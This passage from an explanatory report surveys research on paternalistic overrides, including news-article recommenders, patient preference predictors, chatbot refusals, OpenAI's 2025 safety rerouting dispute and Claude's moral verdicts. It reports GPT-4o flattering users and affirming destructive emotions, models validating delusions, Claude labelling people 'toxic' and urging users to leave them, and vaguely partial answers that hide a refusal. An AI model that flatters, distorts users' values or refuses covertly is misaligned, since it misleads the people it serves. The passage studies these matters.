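| Measure | Aimed at actual preference | Aimed at ideal preference | d |
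|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | n/a |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | 0.37 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | 0.20 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | 0.32 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | 0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | 0.09 |

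People were less keen to read the articles that matched their predicted ideals, and they enjoyed them less, but they felt better off for having read them. They also had a higher opinion of the company, which is the closest of these measures to perceived legitimacy. The effects on willingness to pay and on returning to the service were much smaller.

Participants may not have been responding to their *own* ideals. Among the original 898 people, the articles the system picked for each person had an average ideal rating of 68.3. If everyone had received the single article with the highest average, the rating would have been 65.1. Personalizing therefore added only about three points, compared with nearly seven when the system aimed at actual preferences. People apparently agreed more about what they should read than about what they wanted to read. The version of the system that aimed at ideals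 leaned toward an article of personal finance tips and away from one about a paternity scandal, and an editor with conventional views about worthwhile journalism might have made similar choices.

The conflict between the two kinds of preference was also mild. When the two recommendations differed, the original participants wanted to read the ideal one almost as much as the other (52.1 against 56.5 out of 100). By contrast, the woman who asks her assistant for cigarettes presumably wants them much more than she wants nicotine patches.

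Khambatta and colleagues describe their system as nudging people toward their ideals, and a recommendation is a soft intervention. But their experiment came closer to an override, because the researchers had everyone read the recommended article, including people who had just turned it down. They did this to avoid comparing only people who had picked their article. Sixty percent of the people with an ideal recommendation read something they had declined. The ideal article's advantage in making people feel better off did not reliably differ between those who had declined their article and those who had chosen it. Among people who had declined, those with an ideal recommendation were also slightly more inclined (by 0.27 points) to read similar articles in future.

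This is weak evidence that people may come to accept a small imposition if it serves their ideals. The researchers ignored the refusals in both groups, so the comparison shows which article was received better, not whether people minded the imposition. The imposition was also only a short article in a paid survey.

### When the informed choice is known

Adding information is probably the least controversial way to idealize a preference. The example of the man held back from a damaged bridge comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought force was acceptable if there was no time to warn the man. If the danger was only possible and there was time, Mill thought the man should be warned and then left to decide for himself. Mill's position implies that people should respect informed choices, and that anyone who intervenes should aim at what the other person would choose if they knew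 the facts, even if the intervener would choose differently.

The economist Max Grossmann tested both ideas in the two experiments of *Knowledge and Freedom*, which involved students and no machines. In the first, 300 choice architects could each let a chooser pick between a sure sum of money and a gamble, or impose one of the options.

To vary how much the chooser knew, Grossmann used what he calls the estimation game. A computer draws *p*, the chance that the gamble ends badly, at random from 0 to 100 percent. The chooser doesn't see *p* but watches the gamble play out *k* times. If *n* of those trial runs end badly, the chooser's best estimate is approximately

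estimate of p = (n + 1) / (k + 2)

With no trial runs, the estimate is 50 percent. Suppose the true figure is 20 percent and the chooser sees five runs. If none end badly, which happens a third of the time, the estimate is 14 percent. If one does, it is 2/7, or about 29 percent. An unlucky chooser who sees three bad runs will estimate 57 percent. After 1,000 runs, the estimate will almost certainly be within a few points of the truth.

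The architects knew that *p* was 20 percent in the case that counted and how many runs the chooser would see, but not the outcomes of those runs. They made a separate decision for each of nine levels of knowledge, from no runs at all to learning *p* exactly. The architects intervened less often the more the chooser would know. Grossmann then compared the two extremes again with 600 students from Cologne and Maastricht. Of these, 22 percent intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds and about 8 percent when the chooser knew them exactly. In both experiments, full knowledge reduced interventions by more than 60 percent.

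So the students largely agreed with Mill about when to intervene. This makes it harder to justify refusing the cigarettes, because the smoker already knows the facts. A designer would have to argue that she lacks self-control or moral insight, which is much harder to show than ignorance of the odds.

In another part of the second experiment, the chooser was uninformed, but the architects learned which option this chooser had preferred at the true odds. They knew the idealized preference for certain, which would hardly ever happen outside a laboratory, yet only 188 of the 600 (31 percent) intervened. The rest let the uninformed person choose, much as two-thirds of Bartling's spectators had let a stranger go ahead with a mistaken gamble. The intervention rate was higher than the 22 percent among architects who didn't know the chooser's preference, but the knowledge may not be the reason, because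 the rate was just as high in a task from the same part of the experiment in which the architects had no such information.

Grossmann also estimated how much the interveners relied on their own taste. In his model, an architect scores each option as

W = φU + (1 − φ)V

where U is 1 if the architect prefers the option and 0 if not, V is 1 or 0 depending on what the chooser would prefer with full information, and φ is the weight that the architect gives to her own preference. Mill's position requires φ to be zero. For the architects who knew what the chooser would want, the estimate was 0.43, which suggests that they gave their own taste nearly as much weight as the chooser's informed wish.

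That figure is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. In a simpler analysis, architects were 25 percentage points more likely to impose the sure sum if the chooser preferred it and 13 points more likely if the architects themselves preferred it. The second effect could be due to chance. Grossmann concludes that the two influences were similar because he found no reliable difference between them (p = 0.21), but that result doesn't establish that there was no difference. His estimates do support the weaker conclusion that architects did not simply carry out the chooser's informed wish.

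The choice was between a sure €15 and a gamble that paid €16 on average but had a one in five chance of paying nothing. Of the 23 interveners who preferred the gamble and knew that the chooser did too, 11 still imposed the €15. Grossmann suggests that people see some options as objectively correct regardless of anyone's preferences, perhaps because an intervener would feel guilty if the gamble failed. Eleven people are very few to draw conclusions from, but a company whose AI acts for its users might have similar reasons to prefer whichever option is easiest to defend afterwards, and to call that option the user's ideal.

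Choice architects could serve a chooser's informed preference more simply by informing the chooser. When Grossmann let them tell the chooser the odds, about 80 percent did. They were 13 percentage points less likely to do so if they expected the chooser's ignorance to favor the option the architects themselves preferred.

### Choosing for people who cannot choose

An unconscious patient has no current choice to respect or override, so hospitals regularly have to act on inferred preferences. Doctors usually ask a relative, called a surrogate, to decide as the patient would have. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that surrogates correctly predict whether their relative would accept a treatment in only 54 to 68 percent of hypothetical cases, when guessing would be right half the time. Bioethicists have therefore proposed a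 *patient preference predictor*, a program that would use the choices of similar people to estimate what the patient would want.

*Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of patients at a hospital in Washington, DC. For 38.8 percent, the most important goal was getting the treatments they wanted or avoiding those they didn't. The questionnaire also described a simple predictor, in which doctors would use a computer to look up which treatments were popular among people of the patient's gender and similar age, education and cultural background. At first, 55 percent thought this sounded like a good idea and 45 percent a bad one.

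Patients were told in later questions that the predictor might spare relatives some stress and make patients more likely to get the treatment they wanted. They then said how doctors should use it if a car accident left them unable to decide.

| What doctors should do with the prediction | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family, who then decide | 54.1% |
| Follow it unless the family objects | 17.7% |
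| Follow it even if the family objects | 7.1% |
| Not use it | 15.2% |

Nearly 79 percent wanted doctors to use the predictor in some way. The true figure may be lower, because about a sixth of respondents skipped the question. Most supporters wanted doctors to use it for advice, and only 7 percent would let it override their family. The pattern resembles the vote on Jason's operation in Bigman and Gray's study.

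Those who rejected the predictor mostly doubted that it could work for them, saying that they were unlike other people or that their family already knew what they wanted. Few objected in principle to acting on an inferred preference, though some worried about stereotyping. A more personal predictor might address the concern about being unlike other people. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a proposal to train a language model on a patient's own emails, medical records or interviews, with permission where possible.

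Relatives also like the idea, but most want control over how it is used. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, but 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether and how to use it. One feared that making it compulsory would "computerize the decision". Although their job was to carry out the patient's wishes, several said they decided by what was best for the patient, not by what the patient would have chosen.

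Doctors were warier in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 400 German anesthesiologists and internists. In written comments, 146 mentioned a loss of humanity in decision-making, while 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 greater objectivity. One doctor wrote, "Irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate, but are not considered here."

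That doctor's comment is a stronger objection to idealized preferences than to the predictor. A predictor should forecast the choice the patient would have made, so if she would have refused a transfusion for reasons her doctors find absurd, an accurate one would predict that refusal. A system that estimated what she would want if she reasoned better might conclude that she would accept the transfusion. The hospital surveys therefore support using an algorithm to infer a choice that a person can no longer express, but they give much less evidence about using one to improve on a choice she can still express.

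Accuracy is a problem whether a machine predicts a patient's actual preferences or idealized ones. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a first proof of concept based on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, and Earp and colleagues put its accuracy at up to 70.6 percent. Developers can measure accuracy by comparing predictions with competent people's answers to hypothetical questions, but they can't check a prediction for a patient who dies. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Idealized preferences are even harder to check because even a healthy person can't report them.

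Patients could avoid some of this uncertainty by approving the inference while they still can. Earp and colleagues discuss the suggestion that a predictor could draft a person's advance directive, the document that records her wishes for future treatment, and she could correct the draft before signing it. Funer and Hempeler (2026) likewise want more investment in digital tools that help people plan their care and record their wishes. A signed directive is a choice stated in advance, so a hospital that follows it relies on the patient's consent as well as on a program's guess.

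### Whose better self?

People may like the idea of a machine that follows their ideals partly because they assume they know what it would do. Psychologists have studied a related assumption about the "true self", the person someone supposedly is deep down. In three studies reported in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that participants were more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad. Observers tend to think that a selfish man who becomes generous has revealed his real character, but that a generous man who becomes selfish has been led astray.

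Participants differed in what they counted as good. In one story, a Christian man believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to think that his attraction was part of his true self. Moral values still shaped the answers when the researchers reversed the story, making the belief tolerant and the feeling intolerant, so a general trust in feelings over beliefs doesn't fully explain the result.

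Architects in Grossmann's second experiment showed a similar bias, tending to assume that informed people would share their own preferences. They estimated how many people would take the sure sum if they knew the odds, and earned more for accuracy. Those who preferred the gamble guessed 60 percent on average, while those who preferred the sure sum guessed 76 percent. The patient architects in Cologne who expected choosers to be patient made much the same assumption.

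These findings suggest how an AI acting on extrapolated volition could attract wide support and then lose it. A vegetarian and a cattle farmer could both welcome a machine that did what humanity would want if it were wiser. The vegetarian would expect it to close the slaughterhouses, and the farmer would expect it to leave them open. Whatever the machine did, at least one of them would be disappointed and might well conclude that it had misjudged what a wiser humanity would want. This is an inference, since none of these experiments followed people who approved a procedure to see how they reacted to its result.

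The evidence for the first step, that people expect idealization to prove them right, is fairly good but indirect. Newman and his colleagues asked about other people's true selves, not about what a machine should do, and Grossmann's architects estimated preferences about money. Some people expect the reverse. Most of the patients who rejected the predictor did so because they thought it would get them wrong. The smoker, on the day she resolves to quit, would want her assistant to follow her ideals because she expects them to contradict what she asks for later. The inference therefore fits moral and political disagreements, in which people think they are already right, better than it fits failures of self-control.

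The second step, that people withdraw their support after an unwelcome verdict, is less certain. Myers and Everett's finding that people's trust in a moral adviser largely followed their agreement with the advice supports it. But the Hamburg students didn't much mind principles of fairness they didn't share, as long as these were applied consistently. The students had only a few tokens at stake, though, and a farmer who stood to lose his herd would probably mind more.

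### How to ask the question directly

None of these studies asked people whether a machine should act on what they would want if they were wiser. Survey answers to that question would be hard to interpret, because each respondent could imagine a different verdict about what they would want. A better study would ask people what verdict they expected and then give them a real one.

Researchers could adapt the method that Khambatta and colleagues used for news articles. One group would make a dozen choices, some private, such as how much of a bonus to save, and some that affect others, such as how much of it to give away. They would then spend a week reading balanced information and discussing the choices with people who disagreed, before choosing again. A program would learn from this group how choices tend to change.

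A second group would make the same initial choices without the week of reflection. They would say whether the program was entitled to act on what they would choose after such a week, and guess what that choice would be. The program would then carry out one decision with real money, following the participant's predicted reflective choice for half of the group and the majority view for the other half. The researchers would pick the matter at random so that the decision sometimes agreed with the participant's stated choice and sometimes went against it. Afterwards, participants would say again whether the program had been entitled to decide.

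If acting on a person's own ideals makes an override more legitimate, an unwelcome decision should cost the program less support when it follows those ideals than when it follows the majority:

benefit of using own ideals = (loss of support under majority view) − (loss of support under own ideals)

where each loss is the average rating after a decision that agrees with the stated choice minus the average rating after one that goes against it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 800 people in each of the four conditions, or 3,200 altogether. Versions with a human decider, or with a recommendation in place of an imposed decision, would need more people but would show whether the machine or the force made the difference.

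The guesses would test the inference about the vegetarian and the farmer. If the inference is right, the people who most strongly approved of the program beforehand would mostly be those who expected it to agree with them, and their ratings would fall furthest when it disagreed. The second group could also do the week of reflection at the end, so that each person could compare the program's prediction with the choice they eventually made.

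A week of reading covers only a short-distance extrapolation, in Yudkowsky's terms, or perhaps the start of a medium one. For a long-distance one, researchers could only ask participants about the procedure.

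## How do users of AI assistants react to being refused, rerouted or morally advised?

Users often resent it when an AI assistant refuses a request or handles it more cautiously than they wanted. Yet many people ask the same assistants for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner is manipulative or whether they themselves are in the wrong, and tend to rate the answers highly.

Much of this evidence comes from users of real products who chose to complain, rate an answer or cancel a subscription. They may not be typical of users in general.

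### Refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared reactions to different kinds of refusal. In the study, 480 participants in the United States made requests to chatbots and rated the replies. The requests sounded neutral, and the researchers supplied a motive for each one. For example, a participant who asked for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone hoping to twist the jokes to offend particular groups. Each participant made four requests with an innocent motive and four with a malicious one, which gave 3,840 rated replies.

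Half of the replies complied fully. The rest were of four kinds, all of which the researchers count as refusals.

| Reply | What the chatbot does | Reaction, compared with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without giving a reason | Worst |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives its reason | Bad, but slightly better than redirection |
| Redirection | Declines and offers information on a safer topic | Bad |
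| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without mentioning that it is holding back | Less than half the damage of a direct refusal |

Participants preferred full compliance whether they were playing an innocent or a malicious role. The role made almost no difference to their ratings overall, and where it did, they reacted worse to a refusal in the malicious role. So feeling wrongly suspected is not the only reason people resent refusals.

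These results don't show that people want chatbots to help with dangerous requests. Zheng and colleagues screened every reply for harmful content, so a participant in the malicious role who got full compliance was given ordinary jokes. No participant saw a compliant answer cause harm. The researchers also couldn't check whether participants stayed in character, and someone who forgot the malicious motive would see no reason for the refusal.

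The best predictor of the ratings was whether the reply matched what the participant had expected. This suggests people might mind refusals less once they know a chatbot's limits. But participants reported their expectations after seeing the reply, and those who liked it may have wrongly remembered expecting it. Participants' views of what was ethically appropriate also depended heavily on which reply they had received. Zheng and colleagues think chatbots' behavior shapes people's ideas of how chatbots should behave, but participants may also have given a reply they liked good marks for everything, including ethics.

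Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but the nine language models they tested seldom used it, and the automated graders that developers use in training often scored it lowest. They define partial compliance as deliberately vague, with no explicit sign of refusal, so some participants may not have realized that the chatbot was refusing them. Users who don't notice an override won't resent it, but they also can't object to it. The researchers didn't test partial answers that tell the user they are partial. OpenAI has moved in that direction. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it revised its published rules in September 2025 to replace refusals with "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near a safety limit more helpful and more transparent.

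### The ChatGPT rerouting dispute

In the same month, OpenAI began a less visible kind of override. Many people had come to love the company's GPT-4o model for its warmth. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an update in spring 2025 made the model so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) described users mourning older models that had served them as therapists and friends. By September, paying subscribers could select GPT-4o again.

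On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a change to the router, the program that decides which model answers a message. Soon, when the router detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models take longer to work through the context before answering, and OpenAI explained that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

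OpenAI had serious reasons to act. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reported that some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions, and that the company faced a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbot.

Testing began on the last weekend of September, and users soon noticed that models they hadn't chosen were answering them. Some identified a variant called gpt-5-chat-safety. One user's technical analysis suggested that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the chatbot's persona. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't notify users of the switch.

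Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28 in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. The router worked message by message, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

Selecting GPT-4o is a stated choice, so rerouting a subscriber's message to another model was a paternalistic override. It was a hard override because subscribers had no setting to turn it off, but a fairly mild one because they still got an answer.

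Bellan described mixed reactions, but TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying users were furious. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one subscriber complained that the model they paid for wasn't always the one answering, that they couldn't lock a chat to it, and that the substitute was more limited. The substitute had refused to comment on the user's appearance in a photo and on an imaginary scenario about company politics. The user also found that the switch persisted whatever the topic, which contradicts Turley's description and may have been a bug, as the user suspected.

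### The case for rerouting

OpenAI gave its fullest defense on October 27, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped it update GPT-5. Clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Concern | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
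|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

These large improvements support the view that a person in crisis was better off with the newer model. But the comparison doesn't quite cover the September rerouting, because the clinicians assessed a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in October. They also judged answers by professional standards and agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI published nothing in that post about whether rerouted users later felt better off, as people in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment did after reading articles chosen based on their ideals.

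Many complaints concerned people who weren't in crisis, and simple arithmetic shows why there could be so many of them. When a system looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is accurate. The share of flagged messages that really show the problem is

share correct = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where *p* is the share of all messages that show it, *h* is the share of those that the system catches, and *f* is the share of ordinary messages that it flags by mistake. For suicidal thoughts, OpenAI estimates *p* at 0.05 percent. Suppose that a detector catches 90 percent of these messages and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others. (OpenAI hasn't published the real rates, so these are invented.) Then only about 4 percent of the flagged messages would come from someone with suicidal thoughts. Somebody who sends 50 ordinary messages a day would trip the detector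 about every other day. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

Some of the router's unwelcome switches may have been what OpenAI wanted, since Turley's "sensitive and emotional topics" would cover a user complaining about a bad day at work.

Users were still angry about the router when OpenAI held a question session on Reddit about its next model, GPT-5.1. The Decoder reported that the announcement drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. Users said the router reacted to fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games and to romantic language. Some asked why ChatGPT let them select a model if it could ignore the selection, and wanted paying customers to be able to turn the router off. One accused the company of discriminating against mentally ill and neurodivergent people who were safe and only wanted to vent. OpenAI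 replied that it had a lot of feedback to work on.

### Where the policy stands in late 2026

OpenAI has since removed most of what users complained about, largely by changing its models. In December 2025 it ended automatic switching to a reasoning model for people on its free and cheapest plans. Storyboard18, a trade news site, noted that the change also removed the safeguard for sensitive conversations. OpenAI said its new quick model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could handle them itself. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) described a system for guessing which accounts belong to people under 18, partly so it could "treat adults like adults". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

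OpenAI has continued to intervene in another form. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that help ChatGPT recognize when a later conversation calls for caution. It is unclear whether safety routing continues. By August, paying subscribers had one model for both quick replies and longer reasoning, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported, and GPT-6 replaced it in October. OpenAI's model release notes up to August don't announce an end to safety routing, and the October entries in its *ChatGPT release notes* don't mention it.

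Rerouting may matter less than it did. Subscribers can no longer select GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't move them away from it. The model they get may still answer more cautiously than they would like when they are upset, but they have no chosen model to compare it with. People seem to mind an override most when they have made a visible choice and can see that something has replaced it. A company can therefore reduce complaints by offering fewer choices, without becoming less paternalistic.

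### How many users minded

The Reddit session can't show what most users thought. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so even if each of the 1,200 comments had come from a different person, the commenters would be only about one in 670,000 users. They were also unusual. The Decoder describes them as highly engaged and technically skilled, while most users never explore the different models and many don't know how they differ. Users who have never selected a model can't feel that the router ignored their selection.

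The people the router was meant to help are probably missing from the discussion. If 0.15 percent of 800 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, that is about 1.2 million people, a thousand times the number of comments. Few of them are likely to join a public thread about a product launch to say that a more careful answer helped them.

Most users' silence isn't evidence of approval either, because many rerouted users won't have noticed, and those who did may not have cared or may have stopped using ChatGPT. A survey could settle this by explaining the router to a random sample of users, including some whose messages it had rerouted, and asking whether OpenAI was entitled to reroute messages.

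The complaints are more useful for showing what people objected to. The forum user asked for notice, an opt-out and control over which model answers, all of which concern how OpenAI made the decision. This fits Bartling and Srinivasan's finding that people were more willing to accept help when they had the right to refuse it. OpenAI could have announced each switch and let subscribers turn the router off, but those most likely to turn it off would have been people devoted to GPT-4o, who may have included some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

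That devotion also makes the anger hard to interpret. Users had protested just as loudly in August, when OpenAI removed their favorite models for commercial and technical reasons rather than moral ones. Some of the September anger was presumably about losing GPT-4o again and would have followed a switch made for any reason.

### Asking the machine for a verdict

While some users protested unrequested caution, others voluntarily let AI make moral judgments for them. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models classified the conversations and summarized the patterns. More than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

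One harm they looked for is *value judgment distortion*, in which a person comes to make moral judgments that don't reflect her own values. In their example, someone who cares about a local forest is deciding whether to support a project that would clear it. If an AI pressures her, without her realizing it, into thinking that economic needs should come first, her judgment is no longer authentic. Her judgment is presumably still authentic if the AI convinces her on the merits, but an outsider would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

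A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, judged by how far users left moral judgments to Claude. In a mild case, a user occasionally asks what Claude thinks. In a moderate case, she regularly treats Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong and might ask whether she is a good person. In a severe case, she systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude and might say she trusts no other ethical guidance.

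Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In the researchers' illustration of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 cases daily. Personal subjects carried more risk. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

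In the more serious cases, users repeatedly asked Claude whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users seldom pushed back. The most common subject was the character of somebody else in the user's life, followed by the user's own behavior and whether a relationship could work.

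Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users risked forming distorted beliefs or left value-laden actions to Claude. The researchers suggest that such ratings may reward what pleases people in the short term, but they allow that people may have a robust desire to defer.

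The ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and each applies to a whole conversation. Users were not offered an assistant that helped them think the matter through, so the ratings also can't show whether they would have been happier with one.

Some users regretted sending romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent of the 1.5 million conversations. In that sample the researchers found nobody who visibly regretted adopting one of Claude's moral judgments. This may only mean that such regret is hard to detect, since a user would have to notice that her values had shifted and return to the same conversation to say so. It is also easier to regret sending a text message that ended a relationship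 than to regret adopting an opinion.

### Chatbots as oracles

People seem readier to ask for a decision when they think they are talking to a machine. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) defines oracle use as asking a chatbot to supply an interpretation, a judgment, a decision or the words for a personal message. An example is "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" Asking how different people might see the boundary doesn't count, because the user still has to make up her own mind.

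In the main experiment, 520 Americans discussed a personal decision about work or relationships that they were unsure about. Half knew that their partner was an AI. The others believed they were talking to another participant, but their partner was one of the same AI models playing a human. Oracle requests made up 20.0 percent of messages in the first group and 11.1 percent in the second. In the first group, 65 percent of people made at least one such request, compared with 51 percent in the second.

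The conditions differed in more than the label, because the models were instructed to behave like a person in only one of them. To reduce this problem, Cheng and colleagues looked at each participant's second message, sent when the partner had replied only once. The gap was similar (16.9 against 7.9 percent), though that single reply could still have influenced it. Most of the extra requests in the experiment were for decisions, such as what the participant should do, rather than moral judgments. People may ask a stranger for fewer decisions out of politeness, or because a stranger's opinion seems worth less.

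This behavior seems inconsistent with Wiesenfeld and Nov's finding that people prefer an AI adviser to provide only information. Cheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch within individuals. In their study, 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude uploaded their chat histories to a program that classified about 140,000 of their messages. The participants had asked for verdicts more often than they thought, and for help with their own thinking less often. Among their personal questions, the odds that a question asked for a verdict rose by about 40 percent a year.

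After reading a report on their own messages to AI, 23 of the 52 participants said they used AI more than they ideally wanted, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. One "felt a little gross" about asking the AI what to do so often. The participants aren't typical, because the researchers selected people who used chatbots for personal matters, and most of those eligible didn't finish the study. The report also divided their messages into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the second label sounds more admirable.

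### Requested and unrequested judgment

The simplest explanation is that people welcome moral judgment from a machine when they ask for it and resent it when they don't. A person who asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative chooses the subject and timing of the judgment and can ignore the answer, while a subscriber whose message is sent to a stricter model makes none of these choices.

But the two kinds of evidence also come from different companies, and one consists of thumbs-up ratings while the other consists of complaints. The verdicts were also mostly about other people. Someone may enjoy hearing that her boss is a bully and still object when a chatbot treats her own message as a warning sign. The rerouting dispute was more about caution and tone than moral advice. There is very little evidence on how users react to unrequested lectures, which are against OpenAI's rules for its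 models.

A rival explanation is that people approve of judgments that agree with them, whether or not they asked for them. In Sharma and colleagues' data, Claude most often encouraged distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought. Conversations in which users visibly adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs up than average. Earlier experiments that Cheng and colleagues review found that flattering assistants made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes without their realizing it. People who discussed a quarrel with a flattering assistant became less willing to apologize. People's trust in moral advisers also depends largely on whether the adviser agrees with them, although they also distrust advisers who would sacrifice one person for the greater good.

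The rerouting dispute partly fits this explanation as well. GPT-4o was known for flattery, and OpenAI had trained the newer model to avoid affirming beliefs that might be delusions. Users rerouted from one to the other lost some agreement as well as their choice of model. But those who asked for notice and a way to lock the model also wanted control, and would presumably still want it if the substitute were just as friendly.

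A three-week trial that Cheng and colleagues reanalyzed also suggests that people don't ask chatbots for verdicts only to hear that they are right. The trial randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. If people wanted only agreement, those with the challenging chatbot should have asked for verdicts least. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4 percent of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5 percent to the challenging one and 4.4 percent to the balanced one. Perhaps people ask for opinions more often when a chatbot expresses firm ones, whether flattering or challenging. These differences are small, and they concern what people asked for, not whether they liked the answers. Agreement may therefore explain why people give answers a thumbs up better than it explains why they ask for verdicts.

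Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying whether people have asked for a moral verdict and whether it supports or criticizes them. If only agreement matters, people should like a supportive verdict equally whether or not they asked for it.

Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 participants how they would like an AI to answer personal questions. Only 6 leaned toward being told what to do, while 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. An assistant that acted on the ideals of those 22 would often have to withhold the verdict they were asking for. Cheng and colleagues have tried prompting and training models to respond this way. If a user asks "Should I do a PhD?", such a model might give information about PhD programs or encourage the user to reflect, but it would not make a recommendation.

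Such a reply would be a paternalistic override meant to promote the user's independence. Cheng and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not how people reacted to it. Zheng and colleagues' participants disliked being redirected. Users might accept such replies more readily if they had turned them on themselves in a setting. Nineteen of the 52 already planned to use AI less as an oracle, and 16 of those wanted to change how they made decisions, for example by trusting their own instincts more.

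## What happened when cars were designed to overrule the people in them?

For a little over a year in the 1970s, new cars in the United States would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers complained so much that Congress stopped the government from requiring this feature. In 2015, three researchers began asking people about self-driving cars that would kill their passengers to save pedestrians, a far more drastic override. With cars, we can therefore compare what people say about imaginary overrides with how they have treated real ones.

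### Cars that would sacrifice a passenger

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* the following year, reported six online studies with 1,928 Americans. In the basic story, a self-driving car is about to hit several pedestrians and can save them only by killing its passenger. If the passenger wants to live, this is an other-regarding override, meaning the car overrides the passenger's wishes for the sake of other people, and it is about as extreme as an intervention can be.

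Most people approved in principle of cars designed to overrule their passengers. Of 182 participants in the first study, 76 percent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second study, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. Participants were less sure that manufacturers would program cars this way. Dietvorst and Bartels found that people think of algorithms as maximizers, which makes this doubt surprising, but participants may have expected carmakers to put their customers first.

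People generally approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but were reluctant to buy one. In the third study, 259 people imagined riding with a relative or a coworker. Even those who pictured a relative rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But participants' median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In the fourth study, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that sacrificed passengers got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

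A small example shows how people could hold both views without being confused. Imagine a large town where everyone owns one self-driving car, rides in it alone and also walks. Over its lifetime, each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to choose between its passenger and ten pedestrians. One resident's risk of dying this way depends on everyone's cars:

| Resident's own car | Everyone else's cars | Resident's risk |
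|---|---|---|
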